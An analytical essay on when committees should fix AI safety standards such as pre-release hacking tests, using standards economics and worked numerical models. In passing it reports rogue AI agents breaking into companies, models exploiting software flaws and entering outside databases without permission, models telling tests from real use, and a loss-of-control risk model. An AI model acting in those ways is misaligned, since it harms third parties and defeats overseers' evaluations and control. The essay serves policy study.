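# When to fix technical AI safety standards while capabilities change fast

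## What a technical AI safety standard is and who fixes it

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets rules, methods or characteristics for repeated use. Existing standards cover railway gauge, shipping container dimensions and how medical device makers manage risk. An international committee has worked on standards for artificial intelligence since 2017, and many of its documents touch on safety, including how a developer should assess a system's risks, test it and keep records of it. AI systems gain abilities faster than committees usually reach agreement. A committee can easily publish a requirement that fits last year's systems, or take so long to get it right that developers have no common rule in the meantime.

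Suppose a committee wants developers to find out, before they release a language model, how much the model would help someone carry out a cyberattack. Developers can't follow that requirement until the committee specifies which hacking tasks to run, which tools the model gets, how many attempts count, whether to switch off the model's refusals first, and what score delays the release. If the committee publishes these details now, new models may solve every task a year later, and the test will no longer separate a dangerous model from an ordinary one. If it waits for the methods to settle, every developer will choose its own tasks and settings, and a regulator comparing two developers' test reports won't be able to tell which model is riskier.

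The United States government spent 2026 somewhere between these positions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, took comments until the end of March on a draft about automated benchmarks, which are set collections of tasks that a computer can score. The notice that went with the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had nevertheless completed a voluntary framework for testing what advanced models can do as hackers, weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) added that the administration had not disclosed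 the document, the metrics or a starting date. The text was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 24 November, NIST requested comments on another draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is what a system adds to what people could do without it.

### What counts as a standard

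A standard is a document that participants have agreed on by consensus and a recognised body has approved. It sets out rules, guidance or characteristics for people to use repeatedly, and its purpose is to achieve the "optimum degree of order in a given context". This definition comes from Guide 2, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by the Oxford governance researchers Roberts and Ziosi, uses the same definition.

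This definition doesn't require the rule to be good. The aim is order, and a mediocre rule that everyone follows provides a fair amount of it. That is often enough for a railway, but it may not be for a test that should catch dangerous models. The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli use a looser definition, which includes any expert body's rule that has force in practice, so an industry benchmark could qualify. The narrow definition suits questions of timing better, because the consensus procedure makes a standard slow to write and change.

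A law binds people whether or not they agreed to it. Standards are voluntary by default and gain force when a statute, a regulator or a contract refers to them. A company safety framework has no legislature or outside consensus behind it, and the developer that writes it can also rewrite it. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards for risk management. These frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises further assessment or safeguards. Companies can adapt their frameworks quickly, but they often do not explain what they mean by risk or why a threshold sits where it does. The international standards have a mature vocabulary and decades of use in other industries, but they are abstract, and their writers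 did not have frontier AI in mind.

Below the standard there is usually room for a technical specification, a more granular document that prescribes the detailed requirements. Some products hardly need one. A manufacturer can build and test a shipping container from the standard alone. Roberts and Ziosi argue that this does not hold for advanced AI, at least for now, because methods of testing move too quickly for a consensus document to contain them. In the cyberattack case, the standard might require a documented test of hacking ability before release, and the specification would list the tasks. (The vocabulary is untidy. ISO also uses "technical specification", or TS, as a label for its own publications in fields where experts have not yet reached full consensus.)

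Fixing a requirement means publishing it in a form that the publisher expects others to follow and that only a formal procedure can change. NIST's November draft therefore does not fix any requirements. The White House framework is harder to classify because it is final, but outsiders cannot follow a text they have not seen. EN 18286, a European standard on quality management for AI providers, clearly does fix requirements. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force to 14 October, after the European Commission had cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Citation is a separate step that follows a substantive review, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

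A standard can be fixed to different degrees. A consortium has not fixed its benchmark if it can replace tasks whenever it likes, but a regulator more or less fixes that benchmark by writing version 1.0 into a rule.

### Who writes them

The main international committee is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which ISO and the IEC run jointly. Its members are national standards bodies, and each country has one vote. By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and was developing 48 more, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's public portal on quality and standards. The published documents include a vocabulary (ISO/IEC 22989), guidance on risk management (ISO/IEC 23894) and a management-system standard (ISO/IEC 42001) that auditors can certify companies against. Guidance on the risks of generative AI was still in preparation.

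In Europe, JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, writes AI standards, mainly to support EU law. The same data sheet lists 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development. The published ones include EN 18286, on quality management, and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, while those on risk management, cybersecurity and human oversight were still drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that "this standard changes everything", which is a strong claim for a quality management standard. EN 18286 is, however, the only harmonised standard for the EU's AI Act so far, meaning a European standard written at the Commission's request to support that law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, adds that the Commission had not yet requested any standard for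 general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and instead pointed their developers to a Code of Practice. The cyberattack test applies to those models, so as of October no harmonised standard for it was in preparation.

NIST is a government agency, and most of what it produces on AI is voluntary guidance for developers. It has drafts on benchmarks and uplift, and its *Guidelines* (2024) include a second public draft on managing the misuse of foundation models, the large general models on which other products are built. In July 2026 it added a testing programme, the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes the programme as a source of exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. NIST also prepares "zero drafts", early texts that formal committees can take up, hoping to speed up their work.

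The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the protocols that let computers on the internet exchange data. Its best-known AI project is a working group, set up in 2025, on how websites signal whether AI developers may use their content. An agreed signal would be useful, but it has little to do with whether a model is dangerous.

Consortia are closest to the testing itself. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, has built benchmarks for model performance and safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, has published technical reports, including some on the developers' own safety frameworks. Both move faster than formal standards bodies because they don't need the consent of national delegations. ISO lists MLCommons, but not the Frontier Model Forum, among the organisations in liaison with SC 42. Roberts and Ziosi also found weak ties between standards bodies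 and the government AI safety institutes. That is awkward because the institutes employ many of the people who know how to run tests such as those for cyberattacks.

### Why some standards enforce themselves

A compatibility standard lets products work together, so each user gains when others adopt it. *Compatibility Standards and the Market for Telecommunications Services* (Besen and Saloner, 1988) describes the simplest case as pure coordination. Everyone wants a common rule, nobody much minds which, and once they agree, no one gains by breaking away alone. The early car industry came close to this. Dozens of small manufacturers were making parts that did not fit each other, and many were willing to pay for a solution.

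A dominant firm, however, may prefer that rivals' products stay incompatible. Besen and Saloner cite a report that IBM refused the specifications of COBOL-60, a common business programming language, for this reason. Firms may also agree that they want a standard but disagree about whose to adopt. The conflict is mostly over this choice, because once enough others have adopted a format, even the firms that lost usually have a reason to follow.

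A safety standard limits harm, much of which may fall on people who neither make nor buy the product, so a developer can lose money by complying even when society gains. Let *c* be the developer's cost of complying, *h* the expected harm that compliance prevents, and *s* the share of that harm that the developer would otherwise bear. Society gains from compliance whenever *h* is greater than *c*, but the developer gains only when *s* × *h* is greater than *c*. Suppose a test costs $2 million and prevents $10 million of expected harm, of which the developer would bear 5%, or $500,000. Society gains from the test, but a developer that considers only its own finances will skip it. Something outside the standard has to make up the $1.5 million difference, such as a fine, a lost contract or a higher insurance premium for developers that don't comply.

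Even if every competitor runs the test, a company that skips it still saves the $2 million and may reach the market first. Besen and Saloner describe a related category, the public good, where everyone would like a standard but no one gains enough to pay for writing it. They expect governments to step in, as governments did for weights and measures. Safety standards often have both this problem and the compliance problem.

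Law is the most obvious backing for a standard, followed by pressure from buyers. In other industries, large retailers have pressured their suppliers to get certified. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will carry over easily to AI, because so many sectors use the same general models that no single customer has as much influence, and a certificate for a model that changes every few months may lose its value soon after an auditor issues it.

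Roberts and Ziosi reject the conclusion that quick, informal bodies should take over AI safety standards, though they see some merit in the argument for it. That argument draws on the history of the internet, where ISO tried to write standards and largely failed, while the newer and nimbler IETF succeeded. They object that internet standards were about connection. A vendor that ignored an internet protocol cut itself off from the network, so the IETF never had to police anyone, whereas a vendor that ignores a safety test faces no such exclusion. They report that some leading AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the formal committees, partly because their products work well without the committees' output.

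A second difference, at least as important for timing, is that flaws in safety standards are harder to notice. Engineers tend to find out when a compatibility standard is bad because things fail to connect. A bad safety standard can look fine for years, with developers complying and auditors signing off, because the missing protection shows only when something goes wrong. So wide adoption is decent evidence that a protocol is useful, but rather poor evidence that a safety standard is.

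The precedent has some value for AI. Roberts and Ziosi wrote that AI companies had little need for their systems to interoperate, but AI agents, which act on other systems for a user, have since weakened that claim. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, describes plans to encourage shared protocols for agents and research on their security and identity. If a protocol that agents need anyway also makes them identify themselves, developers would adopt that safety feature along with the protocol, and it would need less enforcement. Testing a model for hacking ability before release would not spread this way, because systems don't need it to work together.

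### Out of date, and hard to drop

A standard is obsolete when it is still in force but no longer fits the technology or its risks. SC 42's vocabulary appeared in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT. The committee later began an amendment, which Roberts and Ziosi describe as adding terms for advanced AI. At a meeting in Seoul in April 2024, it extended the timetable to 36 months, with publication due on 26 October 2026 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). For most of four years, then, the international reference for AI terms predated the systems most people now mean by AI. The damage was probably modest, because adding definitions doesn't force anyone to rebuild a product.

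Lock-in is the persistence of a standard after a better one is known, because switching costs too much or needs everyone to move together. Besen and Saloner use the example of traffic, where it matters little in principle which side of the road people drive on, but people who own vehicles suited to one side want to keep it. Swedes voted overwhelmingly against moving from the left to the right, but the country switched anyway in the late 1960s. The left-hand rule still worked, and its main fault was that neighbouring countries drove on the right.

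Both conditions can also occur in one document. Suppose the committee fixes its cyberattack test at forty tasks, and a law then accepts a pass as proof of compliance. Two years later every new model, harmless or dangerous, solves all forty. Everyone involved may know the test is useless, but developers have built their release process around it, customers have named it in contracts, and the regulator cannot remove it without leaving a gap until a replacement is ready. A developer with a better test has to run the old one too. Besen and Saloner mention railway workers who opposed a common gauge because their jobs depended on resetting the wheels of rolling stock where one gauge met another. An auditor whose business is certifying the forty tasks would have much the same reason to oppose a new test.

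## Deciding whether to fix a standard now or wait

A committee that knows its forty hacking tasks would be hard to remove once published has a decent reason to wait. It could let developers run their own tests for two years, find out which tests identify the dangerous models, and then write the standard. In the meantime, though, some developers will release models that a common test would have held back. Economists have modelled a simpler version of this choice, mostly for products that have to work together. Their analyses leave out much of what makes safety difficult, but they specify what a delay must achieve to be worthwhile.

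### A model of early and late standards

In *Standardization and Experimentation*, Choi (1994) imagined two users choosing between two technologies. The users could be two AI developers, and the technologies two methods of testing a model for hacking ability. Both methods look equally promising at first, and nobody knows how good either one is until someone has used it.

In each of two periods, a developer gets the value of the method it uses, plus a benefit *D* if the other developer uses the same method. For a safety test, *D* would be the gain from results that customers and regulators can compare. A developer that changes method between the periods pays a switching cost *s*, for example to rebuild software and retrain staff. Both developers value a gain in the second period at *d* times the same gain in the first, where *d* is between 0 and 1.

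Before the first period, the two developers agree on a plan. They can standardise at once, in which case both adopt A and collect *D* twice. They will never learn what B was worth, and Choi assumes *s* is high enough to stop them abandoning even a disappointing A for an untried B. Or they can experiment, with one using A and the other B. Each forgoes *D* in the first period, but both values then become public, and whoever picked the worse method can pay *s* to switch to the better one.

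Choi works out the comparison for a simple case. Each method is worth either *vH* (high) or *vL* (low) with equal probability, and the correlation *r* measures how far the two values go together. The chance that a given developer ends up with the bad method while the other has the good one is (1 − *r*)/4, and switching then brings it *vH* − *vL* − *s*, leaving *D* aside. When the methods turn out equally good, neither developer moves, because compatibility alone doesn't justify the switching cost, and both lose *D* a second time. For each developer, the advantage of experimenting first is therefore

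*d*(1 − *r*)/4 × (*vH* − *vL* − *s*) − *D* × (1 + *d*(1 + *r*)/2).

Suppose *r* = 0, *d* = 0.9, *vH* − *vL* = 100 and *s* = 55, in whatever unit the developers use for costs. The possible gain from experimenting is 0.225 × 45, or about 10.1, and each unit of *D* subtracts 1.45 from it. Experimenting is therefore better by 2.9 if compatibility is worth 5, and worse by 4.4 if it is worth 10. The two options break even when compatibility is worth about 7.

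Seven is low given that a good method is worth 100 more than a bad one. Three times out of four, the trial gives a developer no reason to switch, because the two methods are equally good or the developer already has the better one. When the developer does want to switch, the loss from switching cancels more than half of the gain.

The correlation also matters a lot. At *r* = 0.5, the break-even point drops to about 3. Two tests made up of hacking-competition puzzles would probably succeed or fail together, so a committee would learn little from trying both. It would learn more by pairing the puzzles with a test in which the model attacks a replica of a company's network.

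Choi's examples come from networking. The industry planned ISDN, a digital telephone service, around common interfaces from the start. Vendors of local area networks, which link the computers in an office, first sold incompatible versions and moved towards standards as they learned what worked. Choi warns against judging such choices by how they turned out. Users who standardise early never find out what the rejected technology would have been worth, which may be why people often count early standards as successes.

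### Why users may agree too early

Choi concludes that users standardise early more often than they should, because after an experiment the developer with the worse method may not switch even when switching would increase the two developers' combined payoff. For example, if *D* stays at 5 and *s* at 55, and the better method turns out to be worth 47 more than the other, the developer with the worse method would gain 52 by switching (47 plus 5 for compatibility). That is less than the switching cost of 55, so it doesn't switch. But switching would also have given the other developer 5, making their combined gain 57, which is more than the switching cost.

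This failure occurs whenever the difference in value lies between *s* − 2*D* and *s* − *D*, here between 45 and 50. Developers who see it coming expect less from an experiment than a planner who could order the switch. In close cases they therefore standardise at once where the planner would have experimented. (In the worked example the methods differ by either 0 or 100, so the problem never arises and the planner's sums come out the same as the developers'.)

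The result holds only if there are switching costs and the developers can't pay each other. In the example above, a payment of 4 would have been enough to bring about the switch. Choi rules out such payments, citing another economist's remark that they are more common in economics journals than in industry. He also assumes that writing a standard is free. In practice it costs money, and he notes that users who leave the drafting to others create an opposite bias, towards too few early standards.

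That opposite bias probably matters more for AI safety. Choi's users hurry because they collect *D* themselves, whereas a developer gets only a small part of the benefit when outsiders can compare safety tests. The large AI companies that Roberts and Ziosi found missing from the formal committees don't seem to be rushing into a premature agreement.

The assumption that a method's value stays the same in both periods fits less well. If new models soon solve every task, the experiment has only identified the best hacking test for models that are no longer sold. Choi mentions changing values and trials that measure a technology's value imprecisely as possible extensions. Both apply to AI tests and make a delay less informative than the formula implies.

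### Rival standards and the incentive to do research

In Choi's model the two technologies are finished, and users only have to discover how good they are. Cabral and Salant (2009), in *Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation*, asked what happens when firms are still improving their technologies. In their model, two firms start with a basic technology and may reach a better one through research. In each period the firms decide whether to merge their standards, choose how much to spend on research, and then collect their profits. Each further increase in the chance of success costs more than the last.

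Under a common standard, both firms share any improvement. If its rival succeeds, a firm has wasted the money it spent on its own research, so each has a reason to let the other do the work. Under separate standards, a firm that gets ahead can bargain from a stronger position when the standards merge, and it takes more than half of the value. Even a firm whose rival has succeeded gains from succeeding too, because it avoids negotiating from behind. Separate standards therefore lead both firms to spend more on research.

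Cabral and Salant prove that firms with the basic technology will keep separate standards if the immediate profit from a common standard and the profit gap between a firm that is ahead and one that is behind are both small. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The firms adopt a common standard as soon as one of them reaches the better technology, so the model supports standardizing late but gives no reason to avoid a standard forever.

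Cabral and Salant study mobile telephony. For second-generation networks, the European Union required a single technology, GSM, while the United States let operators choose and at one point had four with nearly national coverage. There was a tentative agreement on one third-generation standard until Ericsson, Nokia and Siemens settled on an incompatible variation of Qualcomm's design. Cabral and Salant argue that such a split can be good for society, because customers on different networks could still call each other and most of the extra cost fell on operators and manufacturers. They don't measure how much additional research the split produced, so the paper shows that rival standards can benefit society, but not that these did.

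Something similar could happen with safety tests. A company that sells hacking evaluations has more reason to improve them while its method might still become the official one, and a committee that picks a winner early may remove that reason. But the model also requires that having two standards does little harm in the meantime, which was more or less true of telephones. With safety tests, the harm includes dangerous AI models that go undetected because no two developers look for the same thing, and it falls mostly on people outside the industry. The testing companies' willingness to keep separate standards is therefore very weak evidence that a regulator should let them.

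### Adding the harm done during a delay

A rough calculation helps to account for those outsiders. It is an invented illustration that neither Choi nor Cabral and Salant propose. Let *h* be the harm that a standard would avert each year if the committee fixed it now, and *W* the number of years the committee would otherwise wait. The harm from waiting is then *hW*.

The benefit of waiting is a better chance of getting the standard right. Let *p* be the probability that a standard fixed now is wrong and *q* the probability that one fixed after the wait is wrong. A wrong standard costs *c* a year for the *R* years it takes to replace it. Fixing now therefore adds an expected cost of (*p* − *q*)*cR*, and the committee should fix now if

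*hW* > (*p* − *q*)*cR*.

Suppose an early standard would avert 10 units of harm a year (*h* = 10) and the wait would last two years (*W* = 2). Waiting would then allow 20 units of harm that the early standard would have averted. Suppose also that the early standard has a 60% chance of being wrong, the later one has a 30% chance, and a wrong standard causes 20 units of harm a year.

| Years to replace a wrong standard (*R*) | Cost of waiting | Extra expected cost of fixing now | Better choice |
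|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20 | 9 | Fix now |
| 3.3 | 20 | 20 | Even |
| 5 | 20 | 30 | Wait |

The committee knows the same amount about hacking tests in every row. Only *R*, the time it needs to correct a mistake, differs, and that alone reverses the answer. Faster revision justifies fixing the standard earlier, and the committee partly controls *R*. It can't make the science of testing mature by next spring, but it can decide whether replacing a task takes a full revision of the standard or a vote by a maintenance group. *R* also depends on the contracts and laws that come to rely on the standard.

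The inequality favors waiting only if the committee learns enough during the two years. If it learns little and *q* falls only to 0.5, fixing the standard now is better by 20 to 10, even when replacement takes five years. If it learns nothing, *q* equals *p* and any harm averted is enough to justify fixing now. So a committee that wants to wait should be able to say who will run which trials in the meantime, and why their results would change the draft.

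Rising capabilities weaken the case for waiting in two ways. They can keep *q* high, because after two years the committee faces new models that it again knows little about. They can also increase *h*. If the standard would avert harm of 10 in the first year and 20 in the second, waiting forgoes 30, and the two options come out equal in the five-year case.

The value of *h* already accounts for the chance that the test is wrong. A test that averts 25 units of harm a year when it is right and none when it is wrong has an *h* of 10 at *p* = 0.6, because it is right only 40% of the time. *c* should then cover only the further yearly damage from a bad test, such as money spent running it, false confidence among buyers, and better tests that developers skip because the official one takes up their time.

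Nobody has measured any of these quantities for an AI safety standard, and two well-informed people could easily put *p* at 0.3 and 0.8, so a committee shouldn't present the result to a minister as a finding. The calculation is more useful for locating disagreements. For example, two members who disagree about timing may find that they agree about how good the test is and differ only on how quickly they could replace it.

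### What it is worth to keep the choice open

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. It explains why a policy that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test may still be premature. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, applied this idea to pollution, where two things are hard to reverse. A power company can't recover what it spends on equipment to clean its smoke, which favours waiting for better information, but greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which favours acting early.

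In Pindyck's basic model, a government can make a single permanent cut in emissions, at a cost it can't recover, while the damage from each unit of pollution changes unpredictably. Pindyck shows that the government should wait until the expected benefits exceed the cost, rather than acting as soon as they equal it, as an ordinary calculation would recommend. The harder the damage is to predict, the larger the benefits should be. With a 4% discount rate and no trend in the damage, they should be twice the cost if the damage has a yearly volatility of 20%, and nearly four times the cost if the volatility is 40%.

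The same formula also accounts for a reason to act sooner. If a pollutant never disperses, action is justified at half the level of damage required for one that disperses by 4% a year. In this example the two effects happen to cancel out. Uncertainty does not in general favour waiting, although people often talk as if it did.

The argument for waiting is somewhat weaker when applied to standards. The policy in Pindyck's model is permanent, whereas a committee can withdraw a standard, though slowly. The government in his model also learns about the damage as time passes, whatever policy it follows, but a committee that postpones its hacking test doesn't automatically learn which test is best.

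*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms should adopt AI, addresses this second difference. A firm can deploy a system now at an irreversible cost, wait, or run a limited pilot. If it waits, it keeps its flexibility but learns nothing about how the system would work in its own organisation. A pilot costs something, but it gives the firm that knowledge while leaving the large commitment for later. A trial standard could do much the same for a committee, provided it remains a trial.

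The paper repeats an older warning that not every postponed decision is an option in the economic sense. An option requires a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible loss, and a real decision at the end. A committee that postpones its hacking test with no trials under way and no date to revisit it has none of these and is left without a standard.

### Waiting while the technology moves on

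Policymakers call this problem the evidence dilemma. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned from a large group of experts after a 2023 summit, has described it in both editions. The first, from January 2025, said that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary" while waiting could leave society unprepared. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study for the state's governor, adopted this wording. A year later, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) raised a slightly different worry, that acting too early can lead to "entrenching ineffective interventions".

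An unnecessary rule wastes money until someone drops it, but an entrenched rule is locked in, which is the case where *R* is large. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) also weigh the risk of entrenching bad policies against the risk of leaving society exposed in *Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They see California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as a way to ease this dilemma by producing more evidence.

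*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026, revised in June), by two MIT economists, models two ways of getting such evidence. In learning by doing, a firm scales a technology up and people see what happens. In learning by waiting, the scale stays the same while side effects come to light or researchers catch up. Learning by doing is risky because, in the model, nobody can scale the technology back down. Learning by waiting delays any benefits the technology would bring.

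In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a firm is more willing than society to take risks, either because it ignores some of the harm or because it keeps an outsized share of the gains. It may also know more than the regulator. They show that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale the technology by a given date, which the regulator sets based on what it has learned so far. Roughly, if such a firm chooses to go more slowly than the cap allows, it must have a good reason to be careful, and a more cautious society would also prefer the slower pace. Among the policies that achieve this result, the adaptive speed limit is also the only one the regulator would not later want to replace, provided the number of technology levels is finite.

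In the model, restraint is valuable because it keeps the technology at a low level while people learn, so they can still stop if the news is bad. Much of the option value therefore comes from waiting to deploy rather than waiting to write a rule. A committee that postpones its standard keeps only the freedom to choose the text. Developers carry on scaling, and when the committee returns two years later, the models it was worried about are already in use.

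Koh and Sanguanmoo don't claim to know where the limits should be or how to enforce them. They also say that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and further scaling had taught people a great deal. That was a fair reading when they wrote it, but it was soon out of date. By November, the Carnegie group was writing that risks once thought hypothetical had become documented concerns, and that models had exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. People had learned about these risks by continuing to build AI systems, but through incidents nobody wanted.

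### Evidence that needs a common method

Some evidence can't be collected without a shared method, so a committee won't get it by waiting. In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues noted that there were no common standards for measuring uplift, and seventeen months later NIST was still asking for comments on its draft. Studies that developers ran in between could differ in participants, tasks and time limits, so waiting for more of them would not have lowered *q* by much.

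Compliance is another example. Bengio and colleagues report that outsiders have made few assessments of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. This is partly because most of the frameworks are recent and little information is public, and partly because there are no standardised external audits. A committee that wants evidence about compliance before it designs a common audit will wait a long time, because there is little such evidence without one.

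Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) value evidence, but argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that setting too high a bar for regulatory action leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. They therefore think regulation should first aim to help people identify, study and debate the risks, and they list 15 goals for such rules. They also point out that calls for more evidence were used as a delaying tactic in the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. That history is a reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't show that any particular request for more testing is in bad faith, and some AI tests are too poor to put into a standard.

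Bengio and colleagues give several reasons for that last worry. Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they claim to measure. Models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and test results before release are a weak guide to behaviour afterwards. If every developer ran the same flawed test, the results would be comparable but misleading. Using a variety of methods offers some protection, much as variety does in Choi's model, because a flaw in one method may show up when another gives a different answer.

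The need for common methods is a much stronger reason to agree early on what developers report than on which tasks they test. If developers all report how many attempts a model had, which tools it used and whether its refusals were switched on, outsiders can compare two different hacking tests and learn which works better. Prescribing the forty tasks themselves would end that comparison, because developers would all run the same test.

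### Harm that nobody can reverse

Bommasani and colleagues use the early internet as an example of the harm delay can do. Researchers were writing about computer crime and weak security by the mid-1970s. In 1988, a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines on the network, and it compromised between 5% and 10% of them within a day. Policymakers kept responding to individual incidents, and by the time the internet had become a commercial system, its security flaws had "effectively become locked in".

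The internet's story is a good warning against delay, but it doesn't clearly support fixing standards early. Its security flaws persisted because engineers had settled early on protocols for a small community of users who trusted each other, and everybody then built on those protocols. A committee could equally conclude that it should act soon or that it should be careful about what it makes permanent. Bommasani and colleagues also acknowledge that AI differs from the internet in important ways, since developers can test a model in isolation and keep more control over its release.

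When the possible harm is a catastrophe, a decision to wait has to account for the risk that builds up in the meantime. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies how a regulator could slow a leading AI developer without knowing how productive safety research will be. Later research may be more productive, but waiting for it leaves everyone exposed to earlier dangers, and a late pause can't undo harm that has already happened. Gan models catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, as having some chance of happening each month. At 1% a month, close to a ceiling that the AI Futures Project has proposed for each company, the chance of catastrophe within a year is about 11%. By the same formula, it is about 21% over two years.

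These figures are assumptions. Gan takes the scale of the danger from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and the model concerns the pace of development, not the timing of standards. Still, it shows a weakness in the simple inequality. Writing the harm from delay as *hW* treats each year's harm as independent of the years that follow. But a catastrophe in the first year also takes away everything that would have come later, so even a small probability of preventing one can outweigh several years of compliance costs.

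The possibility of catastrophe doesn't always favour fixing a standard now, because a poor test can make a catastrophe more likely. For instance, a developer whose staff had doubts about a model might release it because it passed. That danger belongs in *c*, and it can be as large as anything in *h*. The decision depends on whether the hasty test would catch anything. A committee can partly find this out for the forty tasks before it publishes, by running them on a few models whose hacking ability is already well documented. If the scores don't put those models in roughly the right order, the tasks aren't yet worth fixing as a standard.

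## Judging how hard a wrong standard would be to undo

A test that ranks last year's models correctly can still fail on next year's, so the committee needs to estimate *R*, the number of years it would take to replace a wrong standard. In the worked example of the fix-now inequality, waiting became the better choice once *R* passed 3.3 years. Economists have argued for forty years about why people keep using standards that they wouldn't choose again. They mostly studied keyboards, televisions and computer networks, where users need to share a standard. AI developers have less need to share one, but they can still end up keeping a bad standard for other reasons.

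### Why users stay with a worse standard

A network effect exists when each user of something gains from other people adopting it. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of railways, which benefit more from a track gauge when more of the lines they connect to use the same one. A better gauge is of little use to the first railway that lays it.

Switching costs, by contrast, fall on a user regardless of what other people do. The installed base is the equipment and skill that people already have for the old standard. When it is large, more people would lose something by switching, and newcomers have a reason to choose the old standard too.

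Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, showed that these forces can make users too reluctant or too eager to adopt a new standard. If the move has to be gradual, early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the temporary losses from incompatibility. Users may then keep the old standard even though they would do better if they all switched, which Farrell and Saloner call excess inertia. But newcomers who choose the new standard strand the owners of old equipment. Because the newcomers don't bear that loss, they may adopt the new standard even when keeping the old one would be better overall, which is excess momentum.

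An invented numerical example shows why developers are reluctant to switch first. Suppose two developers run an old hacking test and both would prefer a new one. Buyers compare scores, so a score on the new test is worth little until both developers have one. Each cell gives the first developer's yearly payoff, then the second's.

| | Second keeps the old test | Second moves to the new test |
|---|---|---|
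| First keeps the old test | 5, 5 | 5, 1 |
| First moves to the new test | 1, 5 | 8, 8 |

Both developers would rather have 8 than 5, but a developer that moves while the other stays drops from 5 to 1, so neither moves. A developer is better off moving only if the chance that the other will move too is greater than 4/7, or about 57%. Economists sometimes call this the penguin problem, after penguins that want to fish but don't want to be first into water that may contain a predator.

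The same two economists had shown in 1985 that the problem disappears if firms decide one after another and know each other's preferences. Once the first developer has moved, the second compares 8 with 5 and follows. The first can foresee this, so it moves. The problem returns if each developer is unsure how much the other wants the change.

Agreeing on a date may not be enough either, because projects run late. In Ostrovsky and Schwarz's (2005) model, from *Adoption of standards under uncertainty*, each firm chooses a target date but misses it by an unpredictable amount. A firm loses *c* for each period in which it has complied and others haven't, and gains *d* for each period once everyone has. In the table, *c* is 4 and *d* is 3. A developer therefore loses more by finishing early than by finishing late, so each one aims to finish slightly after the other, and they won't keep to any date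 they agree on.

Ostrovsky and Schwarz prove that, for patient firms, a standard can succeed without outside help only if the firms' values of *c*/(*c* + *d*) add up to less than 1. Here they add up to 8/7, so the change fails, however small the uncertainty about dates. With ten identical firms, *d* would have to be more than nine times *c*. The requirement is this strict because, by assumption, nobody benefits until everyone has moved. Ostrovsky and Schwarz expect firms in this position to build institutions that solve the problem, such as contracts or shared ownership. A regulator that fines latecomers could also solve it.

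None of this explains how a poor standard gets ahead in the first place. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them. In his model, users arrive in random order and choose between two options. Suppose half of them initially value test A at 10 and test B at 6, and the other half value A at 6 and B at 10. Suppose also that each earlier adopter adds 1 to a test's value, because its tools get better and more people know how to run it.

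Once A is five adopters ahead, even a developer who prefers B gets more from A (11) than from B (10), so everyone who arrives later chooses A. With these numbers, one of the tests gets that far ahead after 25 arrivals on average, and which one is a matter of chance. Arthur concludes that the winner isn't necessarily the efficient choice and that ordinary taxes or subsidies won't easily displace it.

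Users who look ahead can still get locked in. Arthur notes that expectations about what later users will choose can make lock-in worse, since people who expect the leader to win have another reason to choose it. The model also doesn't require users to be compatible with each other. A developer that never compares its scores with anyone's still gains when a hundred others have already found the bugs in its test, so safety standards can get locked in even where network effects are weak.

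### The dispute over QWERTY

The usual example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, though economists still disagree about what it shows. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the layout to the 1870s, when the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys to stop the metal typebars from jamming. The United States can't have had many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rivals soon offered designs that avoided the jams, some with more sensible layouts.

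David argues that touch typing, which arrived late in that decade, decided which keyboard layout won. Typists' skills had to match their keyboards, the whole system became cheaper to use as one layout spread, and trained typists couldn't easily unlearn it. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as better engineering was removing the original reason for it.

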